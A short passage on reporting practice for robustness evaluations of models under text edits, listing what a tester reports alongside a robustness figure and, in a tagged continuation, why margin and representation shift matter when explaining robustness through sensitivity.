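A tester who reports a robustness figure should also report the task, the accuracy on unaltered texts, the edits, and the correct answer after each edit. The tester should also state how many edits were tried for each text, whether the figure is an average or the worst case found, and how the model generated its answers. If the model samples its answers at random, the report also needs a baseline for how much the answers vary without edits, like the one Rauba and colleagues use.

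Whether the answer changes depends on the margin and on how far the representation moves along the readout direction, so anyone who uses sensitivity to explain robustness should also report both.
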